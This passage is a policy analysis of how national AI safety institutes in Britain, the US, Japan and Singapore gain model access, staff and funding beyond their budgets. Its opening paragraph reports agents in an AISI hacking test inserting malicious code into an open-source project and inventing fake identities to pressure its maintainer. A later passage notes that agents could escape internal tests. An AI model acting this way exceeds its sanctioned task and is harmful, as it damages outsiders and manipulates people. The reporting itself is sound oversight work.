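Testing models without their protections can also expose outsiders to harm. In the summer of 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a single hacking challenge 122 times across several models. It found that in ten of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had its cyber classifiers switched off. Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, reported that agents tried to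 insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer into approving it. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, and the episode produced a valuable finding about how the models behave.

### Mythos and the interruption of autumn 2026

The value to Britain of access to unreleased models was clearest in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The company withheld the model from general release because it feared that Mythos could find and exploit weaknesses in networks around the world. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement.

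AISI found Mythos substantially better at cyberattacks than any model it had tested before. The UK government reported this to business leaders in an open letter the week after Anthropic's announcement. The letter also gave AISI's estimate that the capabilities of the most advanced models were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously. AISI's testing allowed ministers to use evidence from their own experts to warn British companies about a model that was not on general sale.

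On 16 June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable before their release, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications* (2026). That month the US government temporarily barred foreigners from using either model. AISI was testing Mythos 5 in late July, so the restrictions did not permanently end its access, though they may have interrupted it.

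On 1 September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners only and did not give it to AISI. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* called this the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the gap in a letter to a parliamentary committee, writing that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. But Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* pointed out that AISI had tested Mythos 5 even though Anthropic had also restricted that model to selected American organisations.

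A likely reason emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from AISI until the US government had tested them. Mint's summary of the story, *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official told Politico that the administration wanted to make US systems secure before sharing the models with partners, and had followed this policy with every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

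Formally, the request only put AISI behind American testers, but that can be as bad as a ban because testing before release has a deadline. If the American review takes up all the time before launch, AISI gets the model when everyone else does. AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 even at launch, because Anthropic wasn't offering it outside the United States.

The reversal came on 11 October, when the Telegraph reported that American developers could again share models with AISI without displeasing the administration (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). The next day the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in a speech at Imperial College London that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Infosecurity Magazine reported this as AISI resuming its testing.

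It is unclear how much access AISI lost. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which matches the time between the Politico and Telegraph stories. Mythos 5.1 had been out for 41 days when Narayan spoke. But de Zoete said in September that AISI still had early access to some of the world's most capable models and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. The Indian Express noted that ministers never confirmed any wider loss. The only model Narayan named was Google's, although the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. AISI has since tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off, so OpenAI is evidently co-operating. Nobody has announced that AISI has received Mythos 5.1.

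AISI's budget did not change during this. It spent about £2.8 million over the seventeen days on the same staff and software as before. The staff could still test open models, and closed ones that were already on sale. But by AISI's own measurements, leading open models are about as good at cyberattacks as closed models were four to seven months earlier. An institute confined to open models in September would have been studying roughly the dangers of the previous February to May. If capabilities double every four months, those dangers were about 30% to 50% as great as the current ones.

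Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary of Financial Times reporting, says that the Cabinet Office had already ordered an urgent assessment of the risks of losing access to the newest models. The Treasury's extra £120 million for AISI arrived on 24 October, after access had returned, and would not have bought access to Mythos 5.1 even if it had come in August.

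### What the usage would cost

Usage is the only part of access with anything like a list price, because companies sell the use of released models by the token. In December 2026, AISI published figures from tests of two OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network it had built with the American security firm SpecterOps. The models had to take control of the network's research systems without human help. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that the median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, or about $2.30 per million tokens. The older GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so these figures presumably apply the usual prices to versions that ordinary customers can't buy.

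AISI ran its summer challenge 122 times across several models, or perhaps 30 times per model. If a full evaluation includes ten challenges as long as Zero Energy, each run 30 times, an institute that evaluates 20 models a year, slightly below CAISI's apparent pace, would need roughly 6,000 runs a year.

| Long runs per model | Runs a year (20 models) | Cost at $168 a run | Cost at $429 a run |
|---|---|---|---|
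| 100 | 2,000 | $0.3m | $0.9m |
| 300 | 6,000 | $1.0m | $2.6m |
| 3,000 | 60,000 | $10.1m | $25.7m |

At 300 runs per model, usage would cost between 1% and 3% of AISI's budget line and between 10% and 26% of CAISI's $10 million appropriation. Most tests are much shorter than Zero Energy, so these figures are probably too high. At 3,000 runs, usage would take up CAISI's whole appropriation. AISI has argued that cheaper evaluations can lead developers and policymakers to underestimate what models can do, according to MLex, and it believes that larger budgets could have improved the results on Zero Energy.

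Even so, the free usage is often worth less than the work an institute puts in. The cybersecurity test Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and a model solved it the first time AISI used it. If five people had worked on it throughout, each on £145,000 a year, the most AISI pays anyone below its senior leaders, their salaries alone would have totalled about £300,000, enough to pay for more than 2,000 runs by GPT-6.2 Astra.

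### Why the rest has no price

Replacement cost cannot be used to value the unreleased model itself. Dunton reported that neither model in the summer incident was commercially available in the form AISI tested. Selling a capable hacking model without its safeguards to anyone who could pay would equip attackers, so a company would presumably refuse at almost any price.

Salaries make the engineers' time look easier to price, but an institute couldn't replace them with agency staff, because the job requires knowing the company's internal systems and having permission to change them. If a company assigned one engineer on $1 million a year to an institute for four weeks per model, the help would cost about $77,000 per model, or $1.5 million for 20 models.

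The companies also benefit. AISI's staff find weaknesses before criminals do, work the companies might otherwise have to pay for, and a company can tell customers and politicians that a government has tested its model. Some of the industry also wants the federal government, rather than individual states, to lead the testing of advanced models, as the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, made clear when it welcomed CAISI's agreements in May. Access is therefore closer to barter than to a gift, and AISI's side of the exchange is already in its budget as salaries. Adding the full value of the access to that budget would double-count the part that Britain has already paid for.

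### The £200 million in credits

The credits that OpenAI and Anthropic promised Britain's biosecurity initiative in October 2026 seem easier to count because they have a stated value. CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* listed "up to £200 million" of them alongside the government's cash, and Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, explained that the companies were providing credits and model access rather than money. The £200 million could count as spending, a discount or marketing, depending on whose accounts it appears in.

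The credits are partly an expense for the companies, because answering the lab's requests uses chips and electricity, but the sum is small for them. Anthropic had operating expenses of more than $12 billion last year, according to CNA. If Anthropic provided half the credits, and they cost it their full face value and were used up within a year, they would add a little over 1% to those expenses. The real cost is likely to be lower, partly because the lab may not use all the credits.

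The credits would be hard to use up quickly. At $168 a run, £200 million would pay for about 1.6 million runs as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's on Zero Energy, or more than 850 a day for five years. Biological research might involve heavier use, but the credits are worth "up to" £200 million, so the amount provided could be much lower. Neither CNA nor Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, gives the period that the credits cover or the split between the two companies.

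The credits reduce what the government pays for these two companies' products, but it can't use them for salaries, laboratory equipment or a competitor's model. If the lab builds its software around the two companies' products, it may keep buying them after the credits run out. Suppliers often give away the first few years of a service for this reason, and those involved here have probably considered it.

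The promise has already worked as publicity. TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million* said in its summary that £200 million "will be invested" in the lab, although the article below correctly separated £100 million of public money from the companies' credits. Reid quoted praise for the lab from Matt Clifford, who leads international affairs at Anthropic and used to be the prime minister's AI adviser. The offer can still be useful even if the companies have commercial motives, and the model access may be worth more than the credits if it includes versions that answer biological questions the public versions refuse.

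The £200 million in credits is best described as a discount with marketing benefits. Very little of it should count toward AISI's capacity, because the credits are for a different lab, whose main job is to use AI to detect biological threats rather than to test AI models. The credits will increase that lab's capacity by whatever useful work they make possible, which nobody can estimate until the lab starts using them.

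### Depending on the companies under test

AISI's defenders can fairly say that no budget would buy the access companies give it. Doubling the institute's funding would pay for more testers and harder tests, but Anthropic would still decide who received Mythos 5.1, and the US government would still have a say in that decision. If voluntary co-operation is the only way to get access, it is much better than nothing. Without it, Britain would have had to rely mainly on Anthropic's own account of Mythos in April.

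The public record so far doesn't support the worry that a tester who relies on companies' goodwill will go easy on them. AISI attributed 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions in the summer incident to an Anthropic model. Its December results, which it described as a lower bound on what the two OpenAI models could do, reflected poorly on OpenAI's assurances of safety. Anthropic decided to leave AISI out of testing Mythos 5.1 less than four weeks after Dunton reported the incident. No reporting connects the two events, and the White House's request is enough to explain the decision, but an institute that expected to lose access after publishing bad news would have a strong reason to publish less of it. Outsiders couldn't easily tell if this happened, because AISI shares much of its research only with certain companies and government agencies.

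Personal ties add to the difficulty. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic. To avoid a conflict of interest, he sold his stake after joining the institute, a choice he described as expensive. Selling was the right remedy for his own interests, but the institute still needs the companies' permission to do the work it is best known for.

Access before release may also come too late. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on the day of Narayan's speech, warned that risks now emerge while companies are still developing their models. An agent that escapes from a test inside a company can do damage weeks before any government receives the finished model. To study that risk, the institute would need to see how companies run their internal systems, which would make it more dependent on them.

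Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI should put more effort into work that needs no privileged access, such as helping British companies become trusted testers of AI systems and developing ways to identify AI agents and trace their actions. They want AISI to avoid overstretching its technical staff, and argue that doing less pre-release testing would free some of their time. This shift would make AISI more resilient if it lost access again. But it would not replace access, because a better British testing industry cannot reveal the weaknesses of a model that only American organisations can use.

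The alternative is to make access compulsory, which would take legislation. AISI says it isn't seeking to impose requirements on developers. At the end of November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He did not propose to compel them. Narayan said in October that "when you're reliant on someone else's technology, you have to be clear-eyed" about how permanent any arrangement is. Congress could oblige American companies to open their models to CAISI. Parliament could make testing by AISI a condition of selling in Britain, but a company that the US government forbade to share its model would have to stay out of the British market.

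## Staff lent by other agencies

To test an unreleased model, an institute needs access to it and people who can judge whether its answers to questions about nerve agents or reactor fuel are right. They also have to judge how much those answers would help someone who wanted to do harm. Few people can do this, and many of them already work for defence departments, intelligence agencies or national laboratories, which may be able to lend them to an institute that can't hire them.

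### Who pays the salary

An institute's budget includes the cost of a borrowed specialist only if the institute pays for it. In the United States, an employee on detail stays on the lending agency's payroll, and the detail can be reimbursed or unreimbursed. The host of a reimbursed detail pays the lender back from its own budget, usually under the Economy Act of 1932, which lets federal agencies buy services from one another. The host's budget total therefore already includes the salary. The lender bears the cost of an unreimbursed detail, so the worker doesn't appear in the host's accounts.

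American law limits unreimbursed details, in which one agency lends staff to another without being repaid, because they let the borrowing agency do more than Congress has funded it to do. The Comptroller General, who heads the audit office that works for Congress, ruled in 1985 that they are generally improper unless the work is closely related to the lender's own purposes and helps achieve them, or the cost is negligible. A physicist from a nuclear weapons laboratory who tests a model for knowledge of uranium enrichment would easily fit the first exception. The laboratory would find it much harder to justify lending the same physicist free for a year to write general standards for business software.

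Contractors run most of the national laboratories, so most scientists there are not federal employees. Agencies can borrow them under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which also covers staff from universities and state governments. A loan can last up to two years and may be extended for two more, and the two employers negotiate how to split the salary.

In Britain, the agency that borrows staff (the host) normally pays for them. Either the person moves temporarily to the host's payroll, or the lender keeps paying them and bills the host for salary and pension, which officials call recharging. A lender can waive the bill, and is more likely to do so for a few days' help than for a year's. AISI's £60 million budget line therefore probably already covers most people on long secondments there.

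When Japan's AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) borrows staff from a company, its host agency signs a contract with the company and pays it a salary on the agency's own scale, according to *AISIで一緒に未来をつくりませんか* (2025), J-AISI's guide for recruits and their employers. If the company pays its employee more than that, it presumably covers the difference, and only the difference is an in-kind resource. For an engineer who earns ¥15 million a year in a job that the scale puts at ¥10 million, it would be ¥5 million. Members of the institute's working groups are unpaid, so the institute gets all the time they give for free.

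In return, J-AISI offers the companies employees with better skills, news of the field within the limits of confidentiality, and priority when they want speakers for their seminars. A full-time secondee also spends a day a month back at the company, reporting on the work and collecting the company's requests.

### The TRAINS Taskforce

CAISI borrows expertise mainly through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* announced the group on 20 November 2024. The founding members were:

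- the Defense Department, including its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and the National Security Agency (NSA)
- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories
- the Department of Homeland Security, including its cybersecurity agency, CISA
- the National Institutes of Health, which is part of the health department

An update to the announcement says that participants came from more than ten agencies by May 2026. It doesn't name the new agencies, and the growth is hard to measure because the founding list could be counted as four, seven or seventeen members, depending on how one counts the agencies and laboratories inside each department.

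Members are supposed to develop new tests with CAISI, assess risks jointly and take part in red-teaming. The subjects include nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional weapons. In a test of nuclear knowledge, for example, a laboratory scientist could write questions whose answers are hard to find in public sources. CAISI's engineers could put them to the model thousands of times, and the scientist could then mark a sample of the answers. Without the scientist, the engineers might not notice that a confident answer was wrong.

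CAISI also needs the other agencies because its mandate is limited. In June 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* gave the centre the lead on *unclassified* evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. Only the agencies that hold classified information can determine whether a model has reproduced any of it. The statement also directs the centre to coordinate with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies on both methods and evaluations.

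Nobody has published how many people serve on the taskforce or how much time they give. In its May 2026 statement on company agreements, CAISI said that evaluators from across government "may participate" in its tests and that they regularly give feedback through TRAINS. "May participate" means only that evaluators are allowed to take part in the tests, not that any agency has sent one.

One Energy Department laboratory, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, did name its representatives. PNNL (2024), published a month after the taskforce was founded, identified two people who both had other roles at the laboratory. Jessica Baweja, a research psychologist, led a subcommittee on AI literacy, and Nathan Hodas led the laboratory's investment in generative AI. Baweja said the taskforce would let AI safety experts evaluate models before deployment. Hodas hoped to explore the strengths and weaknesses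 of new AI to inform decisions about safeguards. Neither role sounds like a weapons specialist's, so they may be useful to CAISI partly because they know which colleagues to ask.

### What a seat is worth

Suppose that ten specialists worked at CAISI full-time on unreimbursed details, and that replacing each would cost $250,000 a year in salary, pension and overheads. Replacing all ten would cost $2.5 million a year, which is a sixth of CAISI's $15 million budget including the technology loan, or a quarter of the $10 million that Congress appropriates. The proportional effect on headcount would be larger. *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (April 2026), a Japanese Cabinet Office slide deck on plans to strengthen J-AISI, puts the American centre's staff at about 30 in 2024, so ten more people would have been an increase of a third.

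TRAINS members are unlikely to work for CAISI full-time, though. If all ten founding laboratories had sent two people each, as Pacific Northwest did, they would have supplied 20 members, whose value depends almost entirely on how many hours they contribute. The figures below assume a working year of 220 days and the same $250,000.

| Time each of 20 members gives | Equivalent full-time staff | Value a year | Share of a $15m budget |
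|---|---|---|---|
| One day a quarter | 0.4 | $0.09m | 0.6% |
| One day a month | 1.1 | $0.27m | 1.8% |
| One day a week | 4 | $1.0m | 6.7% |
| Full-time | 20 | $5.0m | 33% |

A day a month seems a more plausible guess than a day a week for people with demanding jobs elsewhere. At that rate, the whole group would be worth about one extra employee. The members from Defense, Homeland Security and the health institutes would add to this, but even if they doubled it, the total would be worth less than 4% of the budget.

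Even if an agency commits no staff hours to its seat, the seat gives CAISI a named person there who has permission to talk and, in many cases, a security clearance. If a model produces what looks like a workable weapon design, that person could determine in an hour whether it would work. Without the seat, CAISI might spend weeks finding the right office and agreeing on terms. Like access to an unreleased model, this help has no market price.

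But an agency can also join the taskforce mainly to learn what CAISI knows. The NSA and the Defense Department have good reasons to learn early what a model can do, and a member who only attends meetings may take up more of CAISI's time than they contribute. The taskforce's published membership doesn't show which members help write the tests. A count of evaluations done with outside evaluators would be better evidence of joint work than a longer list of agencies, but CAISI has not given one.

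CAISI also has little control over the group it chairs, since it can call a meeting but can't order an NSA analyst to attend. Its influence over the members depends on its standing, which fell in June 2026, when the White House stopped it from publishing assessments. Some officials complained that a new executive order had directed a new group to do work CAISI was already doing, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. A national security memorandum issued the same month left CAISI out of its section on AI threats. CAISI was still evaluating models and coordinating with other agencies. But the new group would probably want the same specialists, and their employers might prefer to send them to the group with the president's backing.

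### Japan's partly borrowed institute

Japan has gone furthest in building an institute out of other organisations. Twelve ministries and agencies and five public bodies take part in J-AISI, including the Defence Ministry and the research institute RIKEN, according to J-AISI (2026). Its secretariat sits inside the Innovation Platform Agency, a government IT body formerly called the Information-technology Promotion Agency. The executive director, Akiko Murakami, is also group chief data officer at the insurer Sompo. As of December 2025, one of her deputies, Kenji Hiramoto, was also running a centre at the host agency.

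J-AISI had 35 staff that month, 20 of them full-time. The Cabinet Office's slides of April 2026 gave 31, including people who also held posts at the host agency or RIKEN. Neither count shows how many were on loan. The 15 part-timers may include staff of the host agency, outside experts, and company employees who come two or three days a week, an arrangement the institute offers to highly specialised people.

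In December 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, set a goal of 200 people for the country's AI safety institute, to match Britain, and told two ministers to recruit them from every ministry, from industry and from universities. Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* reported that a draft of the national AI plan called for doubling the staff "immediately". The Cabinet Office plans to have 60 people in the 2026 financial year and 100 by 2028. *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026), adopted in July, calls for a "whole-of-government effort" to recruit people with technical expertise.

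To help reach 60 staff, the Cabinet Office began asking ministries in mid-February 2026 to lend 13 officials for one or two years each, with arrivals between April and July. It provisionally divided their work as follows.

| Work | Officials |
|---|---|
| Guidelines for testing AI in fields such as health care, robotics, finance and education, with data quality and certification | 5 |
| Running the institute, including accounts, contracts and personnel | 3 |
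| AI security and national security | 3 |
| Liaison with foreign institutes | 1 |
| Surveying how people use AI, including improper uses | 1 |

These officials would make up more than two-fifths of the increase from 31 people to 60, but few of them would test models. The Cabinet Office wanted middle-ranking civil servants, while the institute recruited researchers and engineers itself. That division makes sense, since ministries have many people who can write contracts or negotiate guidelines but few who can analyse a model in technical detail. The loans free technical staff from administration, which is useful but worth less than $250,000 per official.

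The governing Liberal Democratic Party wanted staff loans for a different reason. In December 2025 its digital policy group argued that every ministry needs its own experts in AI safety and security. It proposed that every ministry send people to the institute, and that those concerned with digital policy send several. On that reasoning, the ministries that lend staff benefit most, and J-AISI serves partly to train people for the rest of the government.

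Japan began borrowing staff when its institute's funding was growing faster than its headcount. The slides list ¥380 million for the institute from the 2024 supplementary budget. At the exchange rate they use, that is about $2.5 million, the same as the value of the ten lent specialists in the American example. The 2025 supplementary budget provided ¥8.8 billion, about $59 million, to strengthen the institute, including by developing test tools and funding work on robot safety at a national research institute. That is nearly six times CAISI's annual appropriation, although a supplementary budget is a one-off sum. An institute of 31 people, many of them part-time, would struggle to spend that much well.

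The Cabinet Office said in April that J-AISI lacked the people and resources to build test tools or evaluate models itself, and had only written guides for companies. It had not looked for backdoors, which are hidden ways to make a model misbehave, or for attempts to steer users' opinions. The US institute, CAISI, had about the same number of people in 2024 and had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. Money and CAISI's access to models explain some of that gap. But it also shows that headcount is a poor measure of capacity when it mixes full-time engineers with people who come two days a week.

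### British staff who came from elsewhere

AISI recruits from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. The Indian Express described its staff as a mix of weapons inspectors, public health researchers and code breakers, but did not say that any were on loan. It put the total at roughly 100, which probably covers only technical staff. The Japanese slides give more than 200 staff in September 2025, including 90 specialists, and a target of 300.

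The best-known recruit from the intelligence world is Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence and cyber agency, who became AISI's interim director in autumn 2025. Transformer, which first reported the appointment in *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*, expected it to strengthen AISI's ties with the intelligence agencies. It did not describe him as a secondee, so his salary was presumably in AISI's budget. He had worked in government since 2007, so AISI also benefited from experience that other parts of government had paid for, which its budget does not show. The appointment was temporary, and by September 2026 Henry de Zoete was the director.

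AISI has also agreed to exchange staff with its counterparts. Britain and the United States promised in September 2025 to exchange "talent between the Institutes". In May 2026 Britain signed a memorandum with Australia that would "open the door to staff exchanges" with the new Australian institute, according to DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. Neither government has published numbers for these exchanges. An even exchange adds no headcount to either side, and AISI might teach its Australian visitors more than it learned from them, because it is older and much bigger than their institute.

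The American exchange also faces obstacles on the American side. Employment at CAISI requires American citizenship, although its careers page mentions other forms of engagement that might suit a visitor. After the White House's request in September 2026 to put AISI behind American testers, CAISI also seems unlikely to give a British secondee a place in its tests.

### The costs of borrowing

Agencies that lend staff tend to want them back just when the host needs them most. If a new model turned out to be unusually good at breaking into computer networks, CAISI would want specialists from CISA and the NSA to help test it, and both agencies would want the same people to help defend the networks. An institute that relies on them might lose its cyber expertise when it needed to test such a model.

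Secondees on short loans lose time at the start learning the institute's tools, and may lose the last weeks arranging their return. AISI's Zero Energy test took five months to prepare, so a secondee on a one-year loan might finish two tests of that size at most. If arriving and leaving took three of the twelve months, each useful month of a $250,000 specialist would cost about $28,000 instead of $21,000. The specialist's knowledge would then leave with them, unless the institute had hired someone to learn it.

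Security clearance adds to the delay. Vetting for the most secret material often takes several months in both countries, and company engineers or academics who arrive without clearance can't work on the most sensitive tests. A four-month wait would remove a third of the time a one-year loan allows for those tests. Staff lent by an intelligence agency usually have clearance already, which is a good reason to borrow from one. Japan plans to use its new clearance system for J-AISI's national security work, and will have to put many recruits through it.

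Institutes also lose people to other parts of government. Jade Leung became the prime minister's AI adviser in August 2025 while remaining AISI's chief technology officer, so AISI no longer has all her time. Oliver Ilott, its founding director, left to become interim head of AI at DSIT. In Washington, officials asked CAISI's leaders to report informally to a White House office. Such moves can give an institute influence it couldn't buy, and Leung's second job gives AISI a direct route to the prime minister. But any count of borrowed staff should subtract the time that the institute's own people spend elsewhere. For example, a chief technology officer who gave Downing Street two days a week would offset about eight taskforce members who each gave the institute a day a month.

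A loan may be most useful as a trial, after which the institute hires the person permanently. J-AISI can do this if the lending company agrees, and it expects some recruits to return to their companies and others to move on to new careers in AI safety. CAISI wasn't hiring in September 2026, so it could not then have offered a permanent job to a specialist who wanted to stay.

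## Universities and partner organisations

Universities and other partners do safety work on their own premises with their own employees, and a safety institute may fund all, some or none of it. Singapore made a university research centre its national safety institute, AISI runs a research fund with fifteen other backers, and NIST convenes a consortium of about 280 organisations. France's national institute, created in early 2025, brings together existing public bodies such as the research institute Inria and the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, so most of its resources already appear in their budgets.

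### Singapore's Digital Trust Centre

In June 2022 Singapore's government chose Nanyang Technological University to set up a Digital Trust Centre, according to the Singapore Economic Development Board's *NTU to set up $50m centre to advance digital trust technologies*. It covered "trust technologies", such as ways to analyse data without exposing it and to verify people's identities online. The centre's *About Us* lists funding of S$50 million over five years from 1 October 2022. The money comes from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the agency in charge of the digital economy, and the National Research Foundation. That is S$10 million a year, or about US$7.7 million at S$1.30 to the dollar, roughly three-quarters of what Congress appropriates for CAISI.

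The centre became Singapore's AI Safety Institute on 22 May 2024, according to NTU Singapore's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024). The designation brought new duties but no announced increase in funding, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us* still cites the 2022 grant. IMDA now oversees the institute, sets policy and deals with foreign governments, while the centre does the technical work. That work includes testing agents, testing AI models in several languages, and studying social effects such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

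The S$50 million is a poor measure of what Singapore spends on AI safety. The grant was twenty months old when the centre became the institute, so if the centre spent it evenly, at S$10 million a year, about S$17 million was already gone. The rest also pays for research on privacy, joint projects with companies and a plan to train 100 researchers in digital trust. If half of the yearly amount goes to AI safety, that is S$5 million, or about US$3.8 million. But IMDA presumably pays its own officials who work on the institute's policy and diplomacy, which would add to the total.

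The grant should also run out in the autumn of 2027. AISI, by comparison, has a planned allocation until 2029/30.

The institute does much of its published testing with partners. It worked with South Korea's institute to measure how often AI agents leak data during routine tasks, and with Canada's to check whether language models grade other models' answers consistently across languages. Sharing the work is sensible for small institutes, but anyone who adds up the evaluations each country reports will count these tests twice.

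### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) largest partnership with universities is the Alignment Project, a fund for research on how to make AI systems do what people intend and keep them under human control. It opened in July 2025 with more than £15 million. In February 2026 AISI announced another £12 million and the first 60 grants in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The fund has now awarded over £27 million to over 60 projects, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000.

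Competition was fierce. More than 800 applications arrived from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and AISI invited 101 of them to submit full proposals. The winners work in mathematics, economics and cognitive science as well as computer science. Some examples:

- LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building an AI system with two parts, one that proposes hypotheses and one that checks them. The parts communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning.
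- Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the economics of incentives to AI, including the question of when a system should remember or forget what it has learned about its users.
- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution, which could make a model's behaviour easier to predict.
- Ben Van Roy, also at Stanford, is writing a mathematical model of how training could produce a dangerously misaligned system, according to Stanford's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*.
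- Bei Jiang, a fellow of Amii, an AI research institute in Alberta, is adapting statistical methods for rare events to the failures of language models.

Jiang's project is probably the closest of these to AISI's own testing. If a model fails dangerously once in 100,000 uses, an evaluator who runs it 1,000 times has a 99% chance of never seeing that failure. A method that could estimate the rate of such failures from a small sample would make every later evaluation more informative. Van Roy's model, even if it succeeds, may take years to affect product testing.

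Few of the fund's sixteen backers have published how much they contributed. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* puts its grant at $7.5 million, which AISI converts to £5.6 million. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* values the cloud computing credits from Amazon Web Services (AWS) at up to £5 million. The Government of Canada (2025) promised C$1 million through the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a research charity.

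| Backer | Published contribution | Form |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | £5.6m | Grant |
| AWS | Up to £5m | Cloud computing credits |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute and CIFAR | C$1m (about £0.5m) | Grants to Canadian researchers |
| Anthropic | None | Includes computing |
| AISI | None | Grants and staff time |
| UKRI and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) | None | Not specified |
| Australia's AI Safety Institute | None | Not specified |
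| Microsoft, Schmidt Sciences and five other private or charitable backers | None | Not specified |

Anthropic's entry is based on Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, which reported that Anthropic and AWS would supply computing. The published contributions total about £11 million. AISI and the eleven other backers without published shares supplied about £16 million if the £27 million includes the AWS credits, or about £21 million if it does not.

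### What the partners add to AISI's budget

The £27 million cannot simply go on top of AISI's budget line, which presumably already contains AISI's own contribution to the fund.

AISI has not published how much it contributed, so the partners' share can only be estimated as a range. If AISI supplied all the money that the other backers haven't accounted for, and AWS delivers its full credits as part of the £27 million total, the partners added about £11 million. If AISI supplied only staff time, they added the whole £27 million. Over two years, a plausible length for grants of this kind, that is £5.6 million to £13.5 million a year, or 9% to 23% of AISI's £60 million budget line.

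But AISI cannot use this money as it would use its own. It can reject a proposal, and because it pays monthly in arrears, it can stop paying a project that misses its milestones. It can't move an economist at Yale onto an urgent test of a new model. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply*, each funder may also score applications by its own criteria and attach its own terms to its grants. AISI's time on Isambard-AI is far more flexible.

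The fund also uses AISI's staff. Each shortlisted applicant worked with a research sponsor for four weeks to improve the proposal. If sponsors spent one day a week on each of the 101 proposals, they spent 404 working days in total, or nearly two full-time people for a year. AISI's experts also advise the projects afterwards. AISI's budget already includes these salaries, so the staff time is a cost of the partnership and adds nothing to the total.

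It is unclear how much of the partners' money would have gone to alignment research anyway. OpenAI says it wants to support independent work outside the leading companies, and might have given its $7.5 million to another fund. Schmidt Sciences (2025) had already awarded more than $10 million to 27 AI safety projects before it joined. AISI can take credit for the whole contribution if the backers would otherwise have spent it on something else. If they would have funded similar research themselves, AISI improved the choice of projects and reduced administration, and those benefits are worth much less than £27 million.

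UKRI and ARIA are the only partners whose contributions affect the share of British public spending that goes to safety. These contributions come from other parts of DSIT's research budget, where they would be counted once.

In February AISI expected to open another grant round in the summer. It now says applications are closed and a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although it expects to run other academic grant schemes. The partners' contribution will probably fall as the first grants end, so it should not be counted as permanent in later years' totals.

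### What a university contributes

Grants rarely cover the full cost of a university research project. Britain's research councils, the public bodies within UKRI that fund science, normally pay 80%, and the university pays the rest. The full cost includes researchers' salaries, part of the professor's salary, equipment, and overheads such as buildings and administration.

A hypothetical project costs £500,000 over two years and has help from a doctoral student whose stipend and fees, £26,000 a year, come from a separate training grant.

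| Part of the project | Cost | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries, equipment and overheads covered by the grant | £400,000 | The funder |
| Remaining salaries and overheads | £100,000 | The university |
| Doctoral student | £52,000 | A separate training grant |
| Total | £552,000 | |

If AISI were the funder, its budget line would already include the £400,000, and the other £152,000 would be the in-kind resource. AISI negotiates its support for each project separately, so it may cover more or less than 80%.

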